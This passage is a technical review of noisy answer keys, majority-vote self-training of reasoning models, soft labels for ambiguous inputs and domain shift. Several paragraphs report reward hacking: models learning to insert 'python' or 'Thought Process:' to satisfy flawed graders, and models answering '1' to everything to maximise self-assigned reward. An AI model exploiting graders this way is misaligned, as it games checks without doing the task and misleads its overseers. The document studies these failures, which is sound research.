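Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50 per cent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30 per cent. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, the grader rejects every right answer, so TPR is 0. It accepts 20 out of every 50 wrong answers, so FPR is 0.4 and J is −0.4. As training makes the keyed answer more common, J moves towards −1. If the model never gives the keyed answer, J is 0 and training on the question has no effect. Random errors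 at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, by contrast, leave J at 0.7 on every question.

Cai and colleagues' correction cannot work for such a question, because it requires ρ0 + ρ1 to be below 1 and here ρ1 alone is 1. This may be why the correction failed in Zhu and Kang's tests.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems and replaced some of the answer keys either with text that the model was unlikely to write or with wrong answers from its current attempts. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 per cent before training.

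| Wrong keys | Model unlikely to write the keyed answer | Keyed answer from the model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Wrong keys that the model could match did more harm at every level than those it could not, as the inference predicts. But training still helped when 70 per cent of the keys were wrong in this way. J was negative on those questions, so something must have outweighed their effect.

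Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the same network answers all the questions, so learning to reason on correctly keyed questions also helps with the others. With half the keys wrong, the model's majority answer became more accurate early in training on both correctly and wrongly keyed questions. If so, the average of J over all questions may matter more than its value on any one. If a share c of the keys is wrong and a fraction m of the wrong answers to those questions match the key, the average is (1 − c) − cm. At c = 0.7 it is positive if m is below 0.43, and at c = 0.9 only if m is below 0.11. This rough calculation fits the sudden collapse in the last row and Qwen's tolerance of 70 per cent wrong keys in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

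A negative average J does not explain Llama's decline at 50 per cent, where the average cannot be negative. Nor does it explain an experiment by Lv and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, that reversed all verdicts on a share of the questions. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.9 without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, although the average J was 0.4. If a model memorises each question separately, the correctly graded questions would do little to offset the negative J on the others. That would connect the threshold with Rahman and colleagues' findings about memorisation, but nobody has measured J question by question in both kinds of model.

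When every answer key is wrong, the average J is negative for any model that sometimes matches the keys, yet Zhu and Kang's model scored higher on single attempts after training than before. The gain probably came from learning the expected format, since an answer in the wrong format earns nothing even when the key is correct.

Random errors can also do more harm than we would expect from J. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing all the verdicts in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, whereas reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A likely reason is the division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are right and the grader wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, but if the grader rejects all eight, the group produces no update.

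Methods from image classification do not always work in reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, keeping only low-loss examples, which helps against random label noise, cut the average score from 35.5 to 18.1 per cent when half the keys were wrong answers from the model's own attempts. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that all answers to a question received the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from it. Yang and colleagues' own method replaces a key with the model's majority answer if that answer keeps gaining support and stays the same over several passes. It raised the average to 41.9 per cent.

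The most damaging errors are those that a model can learn to trigger, because J can look excellent at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". Few answers contained it at first, but those that did received a full reward, so training made them more common. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound grader. When the trigger worked only half the time, its advantage was too small and the model did not exploit it. In another case, the grader was a language model that accepted stock opening phrases as answers. By the end, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

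## Language models trained on their own majority answers

With a majority-vote reward, the model's own answers take the place of the grader. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use this procedure:

1. The model writes several answers, for example 32, to each question in a small batch.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and groups the identical ones.
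3. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each answer that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
5. The program makes one reinforcement-learning update with these rewards, as it would with an answer key.
6. The updated model answers the next batch and so produces the next pseudo-labels.

When a language model trains on its own majority answers, the same network is both teacher and student, so the teacher changes after every update. The method uses no threshold to filter out uncertain pseudo-labels, and the training set contains no ground-truth labels. Finding the majority answer adds almost no computation, because reinforcement learning already samples many answers per question. The method relies on a model's most common answer tending to be right more often than a single sampled answer. A student that always gave its teacher's majority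 answer would therefore usually be more accurate than the teacher.

### A vote of 18 to 14

Suppose 14 of the 32 answers to a question are right and the other 18 share one wrong answer, which becomes the pseudo-label. The mean reward is 18/32, or 0.5625, and the standard deviation is 0.496. Under GRPO, each wrong answer has an advantage of 0.88 and each right answer has an advantage of −1.13, so the update makes the wrong answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely. J is −1 for this question because every wrong answer matches the pseudo-label and no right answer does. If four of the 18 had been right, J would have been 1.

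Wrong answers win the vote only if enough of them are the same. If no more than 13 of the 18 wrong answers had been the same, the right answer would have won with 14 votes.

Chance also affects the vote. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 14/32, about 19 per cent of 32-answer samples will have a correct majority and another 11 per cent will tie. With 64 answers, only 13 per cent will have a correct majority. A larger sample therefore makes the vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on AMC problems was steadier with larger samples, but that on AIME 2025 the majority answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were almost always wrong. Agreement among that model's answers rose towards 100 per cent, and its accuracy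 fell to zero.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems without using the answers. They took 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection mostly from a competition-training website. Each update used 16 questions. They also trained a separate copy of the model with the true answers, then tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems.

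At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's average score, whichever training set it used. With MATH and the past AIME problems, the peak score matched that of training on true answers, within statistical error. With DAPO, the score at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at 75 per cent of the final score with true answers, and then fell, while training on true answers kept improving the model.

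As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the starting model. After the collapse, the model answered every question with a nearly random string of tokens followed by almost the same final answer. The decline began during the first pass through the DAPO data, but only after more than two passes through the easier MATH problems.

Some of the early gain probably had little to do with the votes, since Shao and colleagues found that random rewards helped the same model nearly as much. But other models also improve. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared majority-vote training with GRPO on true answers for one Llama and two Qwen models. The two methods scored within a point of each other on MATH-500, and majority voting raised the starting scores by 1.8 to 4.2 points. For a time, a model can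 therefore learn about as much from its own votes as from an answer key. It is less clear which models benefit, since Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models in their tests.

### Why one answer to everything is optimal

The average reward on a question is the share of answers that match the most common one. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten averages about 0.9, while one that answers "1" to every question, including new ones, averages 1.0. That is the maximum, so a fixed answer is optimal under this reward. Answering every question correctly every time would also average 1.0, but it is far harder to learn. Once all the answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the votes provide no training signal that could reverse the collapse.

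*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base was answering "1" to nearly every problem by the end of training. Its training reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, but its accuracy had fallen from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose true answer was 1.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this kind of collapse needs a steady supply of new questions. When they trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer for each problem and its accuracy stayed high. Once the votes were unanimous, the updates stopped. With a large data set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its answers differ, and it can earn the full reward on all of them by always giving the same answer. The result on AIME 2025 shows that a small data set does not protect a model whose votes are wrong from the start.

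### A proof for one question at a time

Zhang, Yao and colleagues also describe the collapse formally. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let y* be its most likely answer. According to their proposition, gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward makes π(y*|x) converge to 1, whether or not y* is correct.

Their proof considers one small update with learning rate η. If only y* earns a reward, the update changes its log-probability by approximately

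η · π(y*|x) · ‖∇ ln π(y*|x)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This quantity is never negative, so the log-probability never falls. It also cannot exceed 0, the logarithm of 1, so it must converge.

The probability could keep rising but level off below 1. It reaches 1 if the gradient vanishes only there, as it does when each answer has its own adjustable score. The proof also assumes that the most common answer in every sample is the model's likeliest answer, which often fails when the vote is close. It leaves out the KL penalty, which would hold the probability somewhat below 1, and treats each question separately, although one network answers them all.

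This last assumption limits what the proposition can explain. A model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the other 40 correctly 20 per cent of the time, otherwise giving one particular wrong answer to each. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. If the most likely answer to each question rises to probability 1, accuracy rises to 60 per cent and stays there. The proposition therefore explains the early improvement and the loss of right answers on the 40 questions, but not a fall to 2.4 per cent, which can happen only if updates on some questions change the answers to others.

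Learning across questions can also help. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on test questions without answers, even its majority answers became slightly more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies such effects over whole batches and examines whether errors in the reward share a component. If they do not, wrong votes on different questions may partly cancel, whereas wrong votes that all favour "1" would add up.

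### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, as a trusted set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on all their test sets, so stopping when accuracy peaked on the trusted set gave close to the best result on each. Stopping early keeps the initial gains but gives up the further improvement that true answers would bring.

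The researchers also tried fixed pseudo-labels, using the majority answers the model gave before training as the answer key. Training became much more stable, and scores were comparable to those from labels redrawn at every update. A fixed key keeps its original errors, but it cannot drift towards a single answer as the model changes.

The researchers also trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, selecting questions either by the starting model's accuracy, which requires true answers, or by the size of its majority, which does not. With either selection, the model kept improving over three passes and reached scores comparable to those from training on the whole set with true answers. The three passes took about 1,090 updates, whereas the model trained on the full set began to decline by about update 600. Large majorities are more often right, so this selection removes many of the wrong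 pseudo-labels, but it also removes the difficult questions, from which a model has the most to learn.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gets the votes from a different source. In one version, Qwen3-32B rephrases each question, the model being trained answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In a second version, the votes come from a slowly updated copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of the model's past parameters. A third version combines the two.

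The table gives the percentage scores on MATH-500. The columns show the model and its training questions.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 72.4 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 86.6 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 78.6 | 46.8 | 42.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 78.4 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
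| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 80.6 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Both | 81.4 | 81.6 | 51.6 | 48.6 |

The version with rephrased questions was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. A likely reason is that a model answering "1" to both wordings still earns the full reward, so rephrasing makes the shortcut harder to find without reducing its reward. The slow teacher remained stable on both sets, but averaging slows the drift without stopping it, and these runs lasted only about 300 updates. Freezing the teacher lowered Qwen3-8B's score after DAPO training from 80.6 to 78.0, so some updating was useful.

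True answers helped most on the harder questions. With true answers, Qwen3-8B scored higher after training on DAPO than on MATH, while with majority voting it scored lower. Even the best label-free version scored five points below true answers on DAPO. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored 94.0 per cent with the slow teacher and 87.2 with true answers. But the untrained model had scored only 27.8 per cent there, despite scoring 72.4 on the harder MATH-500, so much of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format.

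*Don't Peek at the Answer* addresses the shortcut more directly by excluding the final answer's tokens from the updates. The reward can then strengthen the reasoning before the answer, but not directly the habit of writing "1". Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on true answers.

### Filtering uncertain votes

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO gives weak majorities disproportionate influence. If a share f of the answers matches the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). When 28 of 32 answers agree, each gets 0.38. When only four agree and the other 28 are scattered, each of the four gets 2.65. The total push towards the pseudo-label is the same in both cases, although four votes are much weaker evidence than 28. The paper's method, SCRL, therefore rewards an answer only when the votes are concentrated and the leading answer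 is well ahead. Otherwise it learns only from answers that it marks as probably wrong.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys SCRL and two related methods. SCOPE combines votes within subgroups of answers with the model's confidence in individual reasoning steps. TTRL-Guard monitors whether right answers are disappearing from the votes and is meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes hold.

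Including votes from earlier training passes can also make pseudo-labels more stable. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Each of eight current verdicts counts as +1 or −1. The method adds their average to the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier passes, and the sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. If the sum is zero, no verdict earns a reward. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 70.9 per cent before training, 71.7 after ordinary majority voting and 72.2 with past votes included. Training on human labels gave 72.5. Adding a reward for verdicts with similar written explanations raised the score without human labels to 73.5.

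Other methods examine the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the model also checks the reasoning behind a majority answer and discards the answer if it rejects that reasoning in most checks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward answers that the model already favoured at intermediate steps of its reasoning. On MATH-500, this improved on majority voting by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

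### Evidence from outside the model

None of these filters supplies evidence from outside the model that an answer is correct. If 30 of 32 answers agree on each of two questions, a rule based on the counts must treat both questions alike, even if the majority is right on one and wrong on the other. Checks by the same model help only if it can recognise an error it makes consistently. Slow teachers and rephrased questions have the same limitation, since the votes still come from the model or a recent copy of it. Early stopping uses true answers, but only to choose when to stop, so it doesn't correct individual votes.

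*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) corrected individual votes by obtaining true answers for selected questions with wrong majorities, which greatly reduced collapse in its experiments. The most effective selection rule requires knowing which majorities are wrong, so its results show what an ideal choice of questions could achieve. Without a KL penalty, one of the models still tended to collapse.

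When an answer can be formally proved, a proof checker can provide evidence that it is correct. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote selects a candidate answer, and whether it earns the reward depends on a proof. This protects against rewarding a popular wrong answer, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the original question. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that proof checkers cannot confirm that it does, so a wrong answer could still earn the reward if the question is mistranslated.

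## Inputs with no single right answer

Some inputs have no single right label, so neither a proof checker nor a better-trained expert can supply one. A mathematics problem does have a right answer, which is why evidence from outside the model can correct a popular wrong one.

### A definition and three tests

An input is ambiguous when its true p(y|x) is spread over several labels, each of which a careful, competent person could defend. This does not depend on the recorded label or a model's prediction. Three other problems can look the same in the data.

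| Case | True p(y given x) | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Spread over several labels | Nothing |
| Question that omits information | Spread, until someone adds the missing fact | The missing fact |
| Wrong label | Concentrated on one label, but the record shows another | A careful second reading |
| Input that is hard for the model | Concentrated on one label, but the model's prediction is spread | A better model |

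The first two rows overlap because a question that omits information is ambiguous as written. The remedy for such a question differs because someone may be able to supply the missing fact.

A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog belongs in the second row. A sharper picture would show which animal it was, but a classifier that receives only the blurred pixels can do no better than split its prediction between the two.

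Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) showed 100 people a text about someone gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people answered that the statement follows and fifty that it is neutral. This pair is ambiguous in the strict sense, because more facts about the flight would not settle the answer. The question is what follows from the text as written, and people differ over how much a reader may infer.

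Suppose a manager asks a database for "our five best customers". One valid query ranks customers by number of orders and another by money spent. The manager probably knows which one they mean, so a follow-up question would settle it. If an answer key contains only one of the queries, a grader will reject the other, although neither query is a mistake like those Zhu and Kang corrected in the BIRD data. Queries that are written differently but always return the same rows don't make a question ambiguous.

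Mistaking ambiguity for difficulty can make training worse. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights examples as easy, moderate or hard based on the probability the model gives to the recorded label and the highest probability it gives to any label. Low-confidence examples count as moderate, and the method tries to make the model confident about them. This is reasonable if every image belongs to one class, as LiLAW assumes, but when pathologists disagree about a lesion, the model should have low confidence.

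### One hundred experts, sixty to forty

Suppose 100 experts examine a photograph of a borderline lesion. Sixty call it benign and forty malignant, and all of them have been careful. Let q be the probability that the clinic's classifier gives to "benign". If the program trains on all 100 labels, the average cross-entropy is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Each "benign" label pushes q up and each "malignant" label pushes it down, and at 0.6 the pushes cancel. The usual shortcuts upset this balance.

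| What the program trains on | Where q ends up |
|---|---|
| All 100 labels | 0.6 |
| One expert's label, memorised | 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 |
| The majority label | 1 |
| A pseudo-label from a perfect teacher | 1 |
| Low entropy, with no label | 1 if q starts above 0.5, otherwise 0 |

Recording one expert's label for each lesion does the least harm of the shortcuts, at least at first. If the clinic has many similar borderline lesions, each labelled by a different expert, about 40 per cent of the records will be "malignant". A classifier that cannot tell the lesions apart will still learn a probability of roughly 0.6 for the majority label. The minority view is lost when the network memorises each photograph's label.

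In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained on one label per image, drawn at random from the human votes. When they redrew the labels before every pass, the cross-entropy against the full human votes was 0.503. Holding each label fixed for 5, 10 or 50 passes raised it to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively.

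A majority label discards the forty dissenting votes before training begins. Collecting more lesions with the same split only strengthens the false certainty, because they would all be labelled "benign". The majority is also unreliable when there are few voters. If the clinic asked five of these experts, the minority view would get most of the votes 32 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect teacher's pseudo-label has the same effect. The teacher gives "benign" a probability of 0.6, the program records "benign", and training pushes the student's probability towards 1. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would exclude the photograph as long as the teacher's probability stays at 0.6.

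Entropy minimisation, which Tent uses at test time, needs no labels. If a classifier gives "benign" a probability of q and "malignant" a probability of 1 − q, the method lowers −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.325 at 0.9 and zero at 1. It therefore moves a classifier at 0.6 towards "benign", but would have moved it towards "malignant" if q had started at 0.45.

Some defences against wrong labels shrink or erase the minority view even when the program has all 100 votes. If the loss is one minus the probability of the recorded label, the average loss is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q, where q is the predicted probability of the majority label. This is lowest at q = 1. Generalised cross-entropy with an exponent of 0.7 gives q of about 0.79. An engineer who assumed 40 per cent uniform label noise and corrected for it with a transition matrix would also get q = 1, because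 under that assumption a lesion that is certainly benign would produce the same 60/40 split.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, since a classifier that gives "benign" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both predict "benign". Their cross-entropies against the experts' votes are 0.67 and 1.85. Standard calibration checks, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, can even give the 0.99 classifier the better score. If the test set contains only majority labels, a classifier that gives 0.6 to such lesions is right every time and so looks underconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) describes this mixing of model confidence with human disagreement as a known structural problem with calibration measures.

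### What a second label adds

Suppose the clinic has 100 lesions that its classifier cannot distinguish, each with one label, 60 "benign" and 40 "malignant". The lesions may all be borderline. Or 60 may be clearly benign and 40 clearly malignant, with differences the classifier has not yet learned to detect. Or all may be clearly benign, and careless staff mislabelled 40 of them. The records are identical in each case, so no algorithm can determine from them alone whether to keep, learn from or remove the minority labels.

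A second, independent label for each lesion helps show whether the lesions are a mixture of clear cases. If they are, the two labels always agree. If the lesions are all borderline, or if each label has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, the two labels agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

To tell borderline lesions from slips, the clinic needs to know how often its staff slip, which it can measure on lesions that nearly everyone agrees about. If the rate on those lesions is 10 per cent, about 10 of 100 labels for a clearly benign lesion will be "malignant", and almost never more than 20, so slips alone would not plausibly explain 40.

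The argument assumes that slips are independent and about equally common on every lesion. If 40 per cent of doctors mistake a benign lesion for a malignant one because of a misleading feature, the votes look the same as those for a borderline lesion. Repeated labels also cannot expose a mistake that everyone shares, such as the doctors' error about melanomas under nails. A 40 per cent vote for "malignant" describes how experts read the photograph, not the chance that the patient has cancer, and a later biopsy might show that most of them were wrong.

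### Training on disagreement

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of these ideas on photographs. It introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained eight types of network on either the standard labels or soft labels, which give each class its share of the votes. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on images of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse". They also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

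ChaosNLI, a data set by Nie and colleagues, did the same for language, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Two of its three parts contain sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. With 100 new labels, the majority label changed for 25 per cent of the pairs in one part and 32 per cent in the other. For example, one text described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the original annotators had concluded that she was listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 answered "neutral".

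To check that the splits were not noise, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people label each of 200 items from each part another 100 times. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones, the two groups' votes on the sentence pairs differed by 0.06 to 0.07. The closest language model differed from the human votes by 0.22 on one part, and on the other every model did worse than giving each label a probability of one third. These models had learned from single labels, and their accuracy fell from about 90 per cent on the items people agreed on most to about 50 per cent on those they agreed on least.

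Recent studies compare soft and majority labels directly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained networks, ten times for each kind of label. They used sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, and texts from POPQUORN that people had rated for politeness. The table gives accuracy against the majority label and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human votes, which is zero for a perfect match.

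| Data set | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, selected | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human votes in all three cases but clearly improved accuracy in only one. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32 per cent, but the figures in the table give reductions of 13, 16 and 32 per cent, which average about 20.

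Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a larger effect when they trained networks from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images. Cross-entropy against the human votes was 0.728 with majority labels and 0.510 with soft labels. Redrawing a single label before each pass gave 0.505, so a program that accepts only one label at a time can still learn how the votes split. With only five votes per image, redrawing (0.560) did slightly better than soft labels (0.586).

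Some of the benefit of soft labels in earlier studies may have come from correcting wrong labels, because asking more people also changes the majority. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, controlled for this by comparing soft labels with majority labels from the same votes. They asked 480 people about images of digits, with about six people per image and the options "yes", "no" and "unsure" for each digit. On handwritten digits that had divided the annotators, one of their networks scored 69.8 per cent with majority labels and 73.7 or 74.7 with soft labels, depending on how they weighted "unsure" votes. Scoring the same networks against the new labels instead of the original ones added about 3 points on these digits, so corrected labels account for part of the apparent gains. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude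 that soft labels improve calibration on difficult images more than they improve accuracy.

In political texts, the benefit of soft labels appeared where annotators disagreed most. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. It reports that a model trained with soft labels found 70.6% of implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for a model trained without them. The two models also had different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

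An average over annotators still hides who gave which answer. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 15 teams predicted the distribution of labels, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The three highest-ranked systems predicted each annotator's answer first and derived the distribution from those predictions. On sentence pairs labelled by the same four people, the best system had an error rate of 12.4 per cent for individual answers, compared with 34.5 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On irony, with 506 annotators, the rates were 28.9 and 31.6 per cent. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether such systems can predict the answers of new annotators.

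### How much of the disagreement is error

Some annotators may misread the question or click the wrong button, and soft labels would then teach a model their mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested how much disagreement comes from such mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. They could choose several labels or "I don't know", and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

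By this test, 129 of 878 labels, or about 15 per cent, were errors. In one pair, the text put the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the statement as following from the text and another as contradicting it. Both later withdrew their answers, leaving "neutral". The objection is therefore right about a substantial minority of the labels, but disagreement remained after all such withdrawals, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair.

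The errors are hard to find without asking the annotators again. Among the 100 labels that the fewest annotators had chosen, 42 were errors, so deleting rare labels would have removed more defensible labels than errors. Ranking labels by how little probability a network gave them during training, which is similar to low-loss selection, put only 24 errors in the top 100, compared with 15 for a random ranking. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. Stronger models may now do better, but the explanations will probably remain useful because they contain evidence that the votes lack.

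Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divided disagreement in the same data into four sources and found evidence of each: difficult items, annotators' stable habits, momentary lapses, and lasting differences in how people interpret an item. Some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did, which suggests differences in interpretation rather than random slips. But the researchers caution that two people may also agree because they share a faulty shortcut, or because both are specialists and the others are novices. Four annotators are too few to rule out these explanations. Before deciding whether to keep its dissenting pathologists' votes, the clinic would need to know whether they follow a defensible reading or lack training.

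### When there is only one label, or none

Most training sets do not have enough annotator votes to make soft labels, and self-training has none for its unlabelled examples. A program can instead use the teacher's whole output as a soft pseudo-label. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compared soft pseudo-labels with single ones. The soft ones raised accuracy from 85.2 to 86.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.2 to 62.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, but both CIFAR-100 results were below the 63.9 per cent achieved by training on labelled data alone.

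A soft pseudo-label preserves the 60/40 split only if the teacher already predicts it, and models don't reliably produce such splits. Pavlovic and colleagues also tested images that blended two digits and had been labelled by a network. People's most common answer differed from the network's label on about a third of them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of language models' labels only partly matched human disagreement.

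Listing candidate labels is less work for annotators, who name every defensible label without estimating proportions, as the annotators of VariErr could. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the total probability that the classifier gives to the listed labels. Suppose the clinic adds a third class, "not a lesion", and the classifier gives benign 0.5, malignant 0.2 and the new class 0.3. If the listed labels are benign and malignant, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from "not a lesion" to the listed labels, and the loss does not depend on how that probability is divided between them. Neither answer is therefore treated as an error, but the classifier doesn't learn the 60/40 split, and it would have zero loss even if it gave benign a probability of 1. A grader can likewise accept either query for the question about best customers.

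During training, a program can abstain from labelling uncertain examples and leave them out. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do this by calibrating the teacher on labelled validation images and rejecting pseudo-labels whose entropy is above a threshold. A 60/40 prediction has 97 per cent of the maximum entropy for two classes, so almost any threshold would exclude it. Excluding such examples avoids false certainty, but the student learns nothing from borderline cases.

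A classifier in use can refer uncertain cases to a person. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should refer every case in which its highest probability is below 0.8. A classifier that has learned a probability of 0.6 for the borderline lesion would refer it, while one trained on majority labels might give 0.99 and not refer it. Referring the right cases therefore depends on preserving disagreement over labels in training. A second expert can settle a referred case if it was only hard for the model. If the lesion is truly borderline, the doctor has to decide how to treat it without a settled label. For the database question, the system should ask the manager what "best" means.

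Another approach tries to correct classes that a model often confuses. Zhi, Zhuo and Wang (2024), in *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation*, designed one for adaptation with noisy source labels:

1. The program gives each target image the label of the class whose average features are most similar to its own.
2. It uses the training losses to identify hard classes.
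3. For each pair of hard classes A and B, it calculates how many of the images labelled A have B as their second choice.
4. It takes the pair with the highest share, provided the share is lower in the opposite direction, and changes the doubtful A labels to B.

With 40 per cent of the source labels corrupted, the method averaged 64.7 per cent on Office-Home, a set of photographs, artwork and clip art of household and office objects, compared with 59.3 for the best earlier method. On Office-31 the lead was only 87.4 to 87.1. Each of these objects has one correct name, so relabelling can fix a confusion between two classes. If the doubtful images were ambiguous, step 4 would replace one wrongly certain label with another. At the clinic, the rule could not even determine which class to relabel as the other, because with two classes each is always the other's second choice.

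## Pseudo-labels carried into a new domain

A change of domain can produce wrong pseudo-labels even when every source label was correct and every input has one right answer. If the clinic's classifier learned from close-ups and now labels phone pictures, it applies its old decision boundary to lesions that look different. It therefore makes the same mistake on every lesion whose appearance has moved across that boundary.

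### Errors on one side of the boundary

Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculate the effect for two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread σ. Let the class means be a distance 2a apart, and let the new domain shift both by s along the line between them. A classifier that was optimal on the source then has a target error of

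½Φ(−(a − s)/σ) + ½Φ(−(a + s)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the clinic's classifier labels lesions by how dark they look, with malignant ones darker on average. The means are 4σ apart, so a = 2σ, and phone cameras make every lesion look darker by σ. The error rises from Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent, to ½Φ(−1) + ½Φ(−3), or 8.0 per cent. Nearly all the new errors fall on benign lesions.

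| Shift | Errors on benign lesions | Errors on malignant lesions | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| σ | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
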